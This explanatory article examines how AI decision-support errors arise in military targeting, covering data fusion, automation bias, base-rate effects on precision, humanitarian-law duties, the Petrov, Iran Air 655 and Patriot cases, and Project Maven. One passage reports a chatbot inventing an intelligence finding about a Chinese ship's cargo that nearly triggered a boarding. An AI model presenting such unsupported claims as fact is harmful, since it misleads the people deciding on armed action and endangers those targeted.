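# Errors of AI in military targeting and decision support: human checks and accountability

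## How AI enters a targeting decision and where errors come from

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose whom or what to attack, match a weapon to the target, carry out the attack and assess the result. Computers have long helped with this. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support software to the 1970s, when it relied heavily on complex decision trees. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from a large set of examples. Armed forces now use such programs to search satellite images, translate intercepted messages, score people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group and draft intelligence reports.

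An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to sort data or to recommend targets or actions, while a person formally makes the decision. Much of the difficulty is that the person's decision may be only a formality. A software error harms nobody until someone acts on it, so harm requires at least a wrong output and a person or procedure that lets it through.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

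An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy uses a similar definition. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Wood and colleagues list anti-radar missiles such as the Israeli Harpy among the early ones.

With a human in the loop, an attack needs a person's approval, whereas with a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself unless the person watching it intervenes. If that person does nothing, perhaps because she is busy, confused or out of contact, the attack goes ahead only when the human is on the loop.

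Decision support by definition keeps a human in the loop, but its boundary with autonomy is not always clear. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a module that guides a drone over the last stretch of an attack if jamming cuts off the operator. A human can also remain in the loop but do very little. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the researcher Arthur Holland Michel argues that one complex system can merge many separate analyses into a single output, where previously people had a part in each. The person at the end can then only approve or reject a plan, which the ICRC calls the "rubber stamp" trap.

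### From data to strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, follows a fictional man named Christo through these steps. Airwars wrote it to show how things go wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often they do. The story is useful for its detail, and Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology it describes.

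A targeting decision begins with data. In the story, an army watching a town across the border has satellite images, phone registrations, call records, social media posts and feeds from hacked street cameras. Fusion software combines such sources. MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, combines satellite, radar, acoustic and shipping data with social media posts, and according to Palantir, analysts can query the result in plain English. The records can be wrong before any model processes them. If a building's use has changed since an analyst last looked at it, software that draws on the old entry will present that entry as current. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) consider this a central danger and interpret the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in these terms. They argue that AI can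 do harm without creating faulty intelligence, by moving an outdated record into an operation faster than anyone verifies it.

In the next step, detection, the army's software scans satellite images for changes. In one month it flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Unusual activity is not necessarily hostile, since a delivery of food can break a pattern as easily as a delivery of rockets. Computer vision, the branch of AI that classifies images, learns from labelled pictures. As the ICRC explains, such a system might identify a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. If those labels are wrong, the system therefore learns the wrong rule, and it may give an unfamiliar object the label of whatever that object resembles.

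AI systems can make errors in unfamiliar conditions even when all their training data is labelled correctly. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes them as brittle, meaning that they can perform extremely well on data similar to their training set but falter in new environments. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that training data can lose their value quickly once a conflict begins, because each side changes its conduct to surprise the other. Training sets can also cover less than their size suggests. The algorithm in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, learned from more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is about nine hours of film at cinema speed, though they allow that the makers probably chose the frames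 with care.

In the story, the army starts from a phone to identify a person. Software intercepts and translates a text sent from a phone that has entered the area around the community centre. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The system uses telecoms records to match the SIM card to Christo, who is 30, although registration shows only who registered the card, not who is carrying it.

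The army also scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and its system classes everyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. About 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras tracked him near one of its bases three times. In a town where the opposing army recruits, a soldier's brother or the man who delivers bread to the base might leave the same record. One innocent fact, such as having a brother in the army, can also raise several of these items at once, in which case a long list of evidence is worth little more than a single item.

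The likely errors depend on the tool. Wood and colleagues compare facial recognition from Clearview AI, a company that has offered its services to Ukraine, with audio software from Primer that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. Facial recognition raises concerns about bias and false positives, where people are wrongly flagged. The concern with the audio software is that it may not have learned the local idiom, since a system trained elsewhere may flag an expression that is harmless in the district where it is used.

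By the selection stage, a system may be recommending actions as well as describing what it detects. The ICRC gives the example of a message that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends long-range artillery. The percentage may be less reliable than it looks. At best, it means that about 85 of 100 similar outputs were correct in testing. A commander cannot tell from it whether the current dust, camera angle or decoys resemble the test conditions. Where several systems contribute to one decision, an error in the first can carry through all the rest.

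Large language models, the AI systems trained to produce text that underlie chatbots such as Claude and GPT, can also produce fluent statements that no source supports, which engineers call hallucinations. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran in spring 2026. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells how a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report.

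*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, published by The Maritime Executive, reports that officials halted a boarding operation after examining a report more closely and discovering that its contents came from a chatbot. By then, military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready. The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned had issued a statement. If it is right, the report's formatting may have mattered as much as its false finding, since readers have no reason to doubt a report that looks like every other. The check came late, and it worked because someone traced the claim to its source. CNN's sources added that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification and selection.

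At the approval stage, Christo's analyst has three minutes. The analyst scrolls through machine-translated posts, cannot verify the translations, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. Command quickly signs off. Such pressure raises the risk of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to do nothing when it gives none, even when other evidence should raise doubt. Experiments such as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) try to measure this bias.

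Even sceptical analysts need time to check a target. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the Iran war (other accounts spread that number over ten days) and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At 1,000 targets an hour, spending three minutes on each would require 50 analysts working without a pause, and spending an hour on each would require 1,000.

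Before a strike, software may help to choose the weapon and estimate collateral damage. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, mentions both as common uses, along with identifying people and objects. The damage estimate depends on accurate information about who is present, which can change as people move. In the story, a drone films trucks at the community centre. Its software labels what four people are loading as large boxes or crates, and classifies the four as military-aged males from their size and gait. The analyst urges a strike before the convoy leaves. The case began with one man's phone and now concerns a convoy and four strangers, and at each stage the analyst has treated the earlier outputs as settled. An accurate missile would not correct a mistaken choice of target.

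The last step is to assess the strike. Armed forces examine the damage to the target, the performance of the weapon and any unintended harm, and AI can help by comparing images from before and after. Images taken from above can show a collapsed roof clearly without showing the people under it. If analysts record the dead as fighters because software had flagged them, they count a false positive as a success, and developers may later train the next version of the software on that record.

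### Flagging people in a large population

Even with clean data and a well-built model, Christo's score would raise a problem that comes from the base rate, the share of fighters in the population the system searches. The figures below are invented because armed forces seldom publish real ones.

Suppose that 1,000,000 adults live in an area and 2% of them, or 20,000, are fighters. A system flags 90% of the fighters and 2% of everyone else. It flags 18,000 fighters, misses 2,000, and wrongly flags 19,600 of the 980,000 other adults. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are military targets, is 18,000 ÷ 37,600, or about 48%, so more than half of the people it flags are civilians.

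A system with such a low error rate can do so badly because there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so a small fraction of the civilians outnumbers a large fraction of the fighters. The same system is correct for 97.8% of the population because it correctly leaves 960,400 civilians alone. That figure is nearly useless to a commander, since a system that flagged nobody would be correct for 98%.

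If p is the share of fighters, this system's precision is 0.90p ÷ (0.90p + 0.02(1 − p)). The software is the same in every row of the table.

| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 50,000 (5%) | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 (2%) | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
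| 5,000 (0.5%) | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

When fighters make up a smaller share of the population, the system flags far fewer fighters but almost as many civilians. Its precision in one group may therefore not hold in another. If developers measure precision in a district full of fighters and the army then applies the system to a whole city, or keeps using it after most fighters have died or fled, civilians will make up a larger share of the list without any visible fault in the system. If the army lowers the cut-off score from seven to six, the system will catch more fighters but also flag more people who are not fighters.

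A second check could greatly improve precision. Suppose reviewers examine all 37,600 names using fresh evidence and, like the software, confirm 90% of the fighters and only 2% of the others. They would confirm 16,200 fighters and 392 civilians, raising precision from 48% to about 98%. This result requires the reviewers' mistakes to be independent of the software's. Reviewers who see only the calls, contacts and translations that produced the score will tend to repeat its errors, and if they confirm every name they receive, precision stays at 48%.

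### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, places three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. A targeting error can involve all three, though the law does not forbid mistakes in themselves.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A false positive can lead them to attack civilians or civilian objects instead. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, which is hard to reconcile with treating a 48% list as a list of targets.

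Proportionality applies even when the target is genuine. It prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Errors occur when the harm or the advantage is estimated wrongly, for example because the software did not count a family or a score overstated the target's importance.

The duty of precautions applies before an attack. Article 57 of the Protocol requires planners to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. Stale records and three-minute reviews fall under this duty. Woodcock and Dorsey explain that legality depends on whether the commander's assessment was reasonable, given what the commander knew or should have known. They fear that high speed will gradually change what counts as feasible. A check that every headquarters once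 made may come to seem like an unreasonable delay.

All three duties bind people. The ICRC holds that software may inform a judgement that a target is lawful but cannot make that judgement, and that the humans who make it remain accountable.

### The case for these systems

One of the better arguments for using AI also comes from the law, which requires commanders to base their decisions on the information available to them. There is now far more of it than analysts can read. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) attributes commanders' interest in AI to their need to integrate a great deal of information quickly when making life-and-death decisions. Supporters add that people overlook things, particularly when they are tired after a night of watching drone video, and that a program searches the last image as thoroughly as the first, so it may find an ambulance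 in the corner of the frame. Better knowledge of a target also lets commanders choose a smaller weapon or a better time to strike, which makes the strike more precise.

The ICRC accepts part of this. Some states already use computers to estimate incidental civilian casualties, and the ICRC suggests building tools specifically to protect civilians by tracking their movements or recognising protective emblems. HCSS cites a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski on using AI to mitigate civilian harm.

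The dispute is mostly about the software's practical effects. Supporters compare the software with error-prone humans. Woodcock and Dorsey object that the two work together, so the proper comparison is between a headquarters with the software and the same headquarters without it. Speed is the hardest benefit to assess. Holland Michel reports some estimates that searching for and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours. A staff could use the time saved to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. *Algorithms of war* (2023), by ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds, examines faster tempo together with the claimed protection of civilians, and the two can conflict. The ICRC, citing US Army guidance from 2016, notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

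## Three earlier cases: a false missile alarm, Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

Armed forces relied on automated warning and air-defence systems for decades before they adopted machine learning. These systems followed rules written by engineers, so their mistakes did not come from training data. But the people supervising them had much the same problem as an analyst with three minutes to confirm a score. In 1983 a Soviet officer rightly doubted a computer's false missile alarm. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread correct information from their computer, and in 2003 American missile crews trusted incorrect information from theirs.

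### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov of the Soviet Air Defence Forces was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker near Moscow. Computers there searched satellite data for signs of launches from American missile fields. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that the system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to respond. An alarm sounded, and the system showed one intercontinental missile coming from the United States, then four more. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) quotes his recollection that he "just sat there for a few seconds" looking at a red screen with the word "launch" on it.

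Relations between the two countries were tense. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Some Soviet leaders also feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, would hide preparations for a surprise attack.

According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), Soviet doctrine required the duty officer to report the attack to higher headquarters. Petrov reported a malfunction instead, and later gave several reasons. His briefings had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles would not cripple the Soviet Union. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground-based radar showed no incoming missiles.

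The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because ground radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. According to doc.surf's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*, the radar failed to confirm the launches several minutes into the alarm, when the lack of confirmation was stronger evidence. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* describes a hunch that Petrov already had when the later launches appeared on the screen. In the book *Army of None*, he calls the radar operators for confirmation and still puts the odds of a real strike at 50/50. If that is right, he did not know that the computer was wrong and was choosing between two possible mistakes. A false report of an attack could have started a nuclear war, while a false report of a malfunction would have used up some of his superiors'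 few minutes of warning.

Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* traces the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops during a rare alignment of the sun, high clouds and the satellite's orbit. Soviet engineers later corrected the fault by comparing its data with those of a second satellite in a different kind of orbit, so that a reflection detected by only one satellite would not raise an alarm.

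Much of this account rests on Petrov's own testimony. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, relies on a 1999 Washington Post report, and WGBH quotes a BBC interview from 2013, thirty years after the event. Many articles tell the same story, but where they draw on the same interviews, their agreement adds little evidence. Nobody can check what Petrov was thinking, although engineers could check the explanation about sunlight and orbits, and people's reasons often become clearer in memory than they were at the time. It is also uncertain how close the world came to war. Scharre cites a former CIA analyst who considered this probably the most dangerous incident of the early 1980s, but Scharre adds that no one knows what headquarters would have done with a report of an attack. Petrov's superiors praised him at first but also questioned him intensely.

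### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had tapes of the radar data and of the buttons operators pressed, so it could compare what the crew said with what their consoles showed.

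The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and it was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airfield from which the airliner took off 27 minutes late. The regional command had also instructed ships, in internal guidance, to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the flight was labelled hostile before anyone had examined it.

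The table follows the airliner's approach, with distances in nautical miles from the ship.

| Time (GMT) | Airliner, from the recorded data | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Radar detects it |
| 06:50 | Climbing | Crew members identify it as an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The ship tells headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles; headquarters agrees but requires a warning first |
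| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 miles away, still climbing | Soon afterwards, a crew member reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit |

The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 because of a brief radio signal. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to an electronic query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner's transponder sent an ordinary code, but one operator's console also registered, only once, a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had pointed the query at the airfield and would have had to adjust it by hand to follow the departing plane. The investigators thought it plausible that unusual atmospheric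 conditions had carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre challenged the F-14 label.

The error about altitude is harder to explain. The tapes show that the plane climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, but the ship's tactical information coordinator repeatedly announced that it was descending and gaining speed. By the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, favoured an explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that does not fit and misperceive the rest.

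The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers relied on this officer while directing the fight with the boats, and the large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently.

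The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a different explanation. Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the Aegis computer had matched the airliner to another number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. The crew member who answered that 4474 was descending was correctly describing the jet. In this version, the system's design is more to blame, because reusing a number during an engagement invites confusion. But it does not easily explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent if his console was showing the airliner. In both versions, Aegis had recorded the airliner's altitude correctly and the crew failed to use it.

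David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the contact climbing steadily without any of a fighter's electronic emissions and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar, whose output he could not see, gave it a better picture than he had.

Crist thought that the last mistaken report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered this unlikely. Rogers had less than five minutes to act after learning of the threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The plane was heading for the ship and had not responded to its warnings, and it could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the contact "until proved otherwise". If Crowe was right, correcting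 the altitude would not have saved the airliner, because the crew needed positive proof that it was harmless and could have got almost none from their consoles in time.

*Time*'s *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported early leaks from the inquiry that placed the fault with the operators, but its headline separates human from machine fault too neatly. Crowe found that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended redesigning its displays so that a captain could tell at once whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Navy also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

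Nobody faced discipline. Crowe found no culpable conduct on the ship and argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the gunboat fight and let an airliner fly into it. A memorandum in another copy of the report, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), directs that an administrative censure be withdrawn. According to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, President Reagan sent Iran a note expressing deep regret but did not formally apologise. The two governments settled in 1996, with the United States admitting no legal liability.

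### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that uses missiles to destroy aircraft and other missiles. Hawley, who has more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, much of it as an Army psychologist, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and has to step in to stop a shot. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistaken identifications are more likely.

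The Army originally advised against using automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that left too little time for manual control. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was placing too much trust in automation, but he failed to persuade it. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

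In the first shootdown, shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, Patriot had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this class were very broad because programmers had based them on many missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought that narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been better.

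IFF should have prevented the attack. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could also have used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the wider air picture, not that it chose targets by itself.

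A person approved the shot, but the crew had only about a minute to decide. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had included little on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. The crew had nonetheless followed the rules of engagement, and according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US investigation found no negligence and nobody was disciplined.

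Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to check again before a missile was launched. This precaution failed on 2 April when, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire once it was ready. A battery launched an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

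*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives US Central Command's different account, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", so agreement between the stations reinforced the mistake, and the command centre then ordered the launch. The accounts disagree on whether the track came from the jet or from interference, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's account explains how a safeguard could instead cause a launch. He reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

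The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two mistaken shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, though they seem very rare as a share of sorties, at one for every 20,500. The two rates differ because of the base rate, since there were far more coalition sorties than enemy missiles.

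The board attributed part of the problem to a mismatch between Patriot's design and the war. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they needed to avoid firing on friendly aircraft. The encrypted form of IFF had also performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that training did not become much longer and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

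### What Petrov had that the other crews lacked

Petrov had a little time, a source of information independent of the satellites, and a reason to doubt the alarm. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot units lacked at least some of these, though missing equipment was not always the reason.

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, since the battery's computer would likely have corrected itself. It is less clear that more time would have saved Flight 655. Rogers had less than a minute for his final decision, but his adviser needed only a glance to compare the shouted reports with the altitude on his console. People under pressure may not use a few spare seconds to check something they already believe.

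Two sources are independent only if they can fail for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds could cause a false alarm from a satellite but could not create an echo on a ground radar. Scharre describes the automatic classification, IFF and the human operator as three independent safeguards that failed in the Tornado shootdown, but the British findings suggest that they were less independent than that. Patriot already used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a crew that took it as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. The crew had also learned to trust the classification. Similarly, the stations involved in the F/A-18 shootdown reinforced each other's mistake, and the sailors who believed that Flight 655 was descending may have been repeating a colleague.

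A check's value also depends on whether its result would be different if the alarm were false. A real missile would have appeared on Soviet radar within minutes and a reflection would not, so an empty screen was evidence for Petrov that the alarm was false. An aircraft that doesn't answer a query may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The airliner's silence on the warning frequencies was similarly ambiguous, since its crew may not have been listening to them. The crews in the Gulf and Kuwait nevertheless treated silence as a sign of hostility.

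The reason for doubt is the hardest of these to build into a procedure. Petrov doubted the warning because it did not fit his idea of an American attack. The crew of the Vincennes also judged the evidence by what they expected, an Iranian fighter attacking on a holiday weekend, and this led them to reject correct data. Petrov's expectation was right, but it would have misled him if the United States had really begun a war with five missiles. His case is therefore weak support for the idea that people should trust their instincts over a computer, and better support for training operators in how a system fails. Patriot crews had some evidence of such failures. A report reprinted by the AI Incident Database describes operators in Iraq seeing spurious missile tracks and wondering whether the computer had imagined them.

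Supporters of automation can fairly reply that these shootdowns do not show that slower or more sceptical crews would be safer overall. A captain who waits for proof may lose his ship, and Hawley himself accepts that large missile attacks require a high degree of automation. Human control also limited the damage, though it came too late to save the three airmen. Scharre points out that people stopped Patriot after its mistakes, whereas a fully autonomous version might have gone on firing at friendly aircraft. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, and they launched no more missiles in that war.

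Such errors also occur with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as a hostile cruise missile.

In all these cases the question was about a physical object, and another instrument could in principle answer it, for example by showing whether a missile had risen above the horizon or whether an airliner was climbing or descending. When software gives a man a score of seven out of ten for belonging to an armed group, an analyst has no comparable instrument to consult, and a proper check may take hours.

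## US strikes with Project Maven, 2017 to 2025

Project Maven began in April 2017, when the US Department of Defense set up a team to apply computer vision to drone video because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), by Bateman and Manson, describes one case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, also wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), the source of much of what the public knows about the programme's early years.

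The programme's founders were thinking mainly of a future war with China, in which they expected to need very fast decisions. Analysing drone video was a pilot project. Commercial programs could already pick out a motorbike or a basket in a film scene, and the team wanted software that could do the same for military objects. By December 2017, workers had labelled about 150,000 images by hand to train it.

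### How Palantir's software grew around the algorithms

Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the team day to day, wanted a digital map of the battlefield in addition to video labels, so that an operator could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. He had hoped Google would build the map, but Google did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, so Cukor took the idea to Palantir. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines data feeds and supports targeting and command. According to Manson, it has about 179 feeds, including intercepted signals and computer vision. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion. US forces used the system heavily in the 2026 war with Iran.

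"Maven" can therefore mean either the detection algorithms or Palantir's platform, and the difference matters after a mistaken strike. If an officer uses the platform to plan an attack on a building that an informant identified, the target has passed through Maven even though no algorithm found it.

Cukor had been an intelligence officer in Iraq and Afghanistan, where he struggled to keep usable records of roadside bombs. According to Manson's interview in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), much of his fight was to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to the people running operations. This would give them information sooner, but it may also have removed some of the people whose job was to question where that information came from.

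The military first fielded the algorithms in December 2017, in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, according to Manson's reporting as cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), published eight months earlier, had dated Maven's first major deployment to Ukraine in 2022. The algorithms did poorly in Ukraine at first because nobody had adapted them to snow or tanks. American staff gathered new satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the software overnight. They then passed locations to Ukrainian forces, sometimes only seconds before an attack, while avoiding the legal term "target".

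### Accuracy and staffing figures

In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts like western Iraq's, where weather can suddenly change the landscape. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Intercept and cites Manson's book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%.

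"Accuracy" in these figures could mean several things. Suppose a video shows 100 tanks and the software finds 60 of them. If it also labels 40 lorries as tanks, 60 of its 100 detections are right, so its precision is 60%. If it instead labels 540 other objects as tanks, its precision is 10%, although it has found the same 60 tanks. A commander needs to know the precision to decide whether to trust a detection, but it is unclear whether the published percentages measure it. They also do not measure how many wrong detections human reviewers failed to catch.

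The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete, because a soldier who is right 84% of the time can watch only some of the video, while software can search all of it and pass its detections to a soldier. The two together could do better than either alone if the soldier carefully examines each detection.

Officials' newer figures mostly concern speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and had taken over much of Maven. Airwars cites his claim that 20 people at Fort Bragg, using Maven and Palantir's platform, did better at targeting than a staff of 2,000 had during the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. In 2025 he also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Neither figure measures how often the chosen targets were correct.

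### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home with two friends after a day at an olive press. According to Shabibi, most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

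Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were civilians on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role in the raid became public only with Manson's book, more than six years later.

Even if Barakat is right, Maven may not have made an error. There was a vehicle, and the published account does not indicate whether the software labelled it as hostile or simply as a vehicle. If it did not label the vehicle as hostile, the mistake would be the judgement that the people inside were a threat, which the commander had to make quickly during a raid. The software would still have contributed to the deaths, because nobody would have attacked the vehicle without noticing it. Better detection reduces harm only if the people who receive the detections can tell whether a vehicle belongs to a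 fighter or a labourer.

Cases like this may be common in AI-assisted targeting. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military has designed its AI mostly to help identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites already on file. Moving targets also leave the least time for checking.

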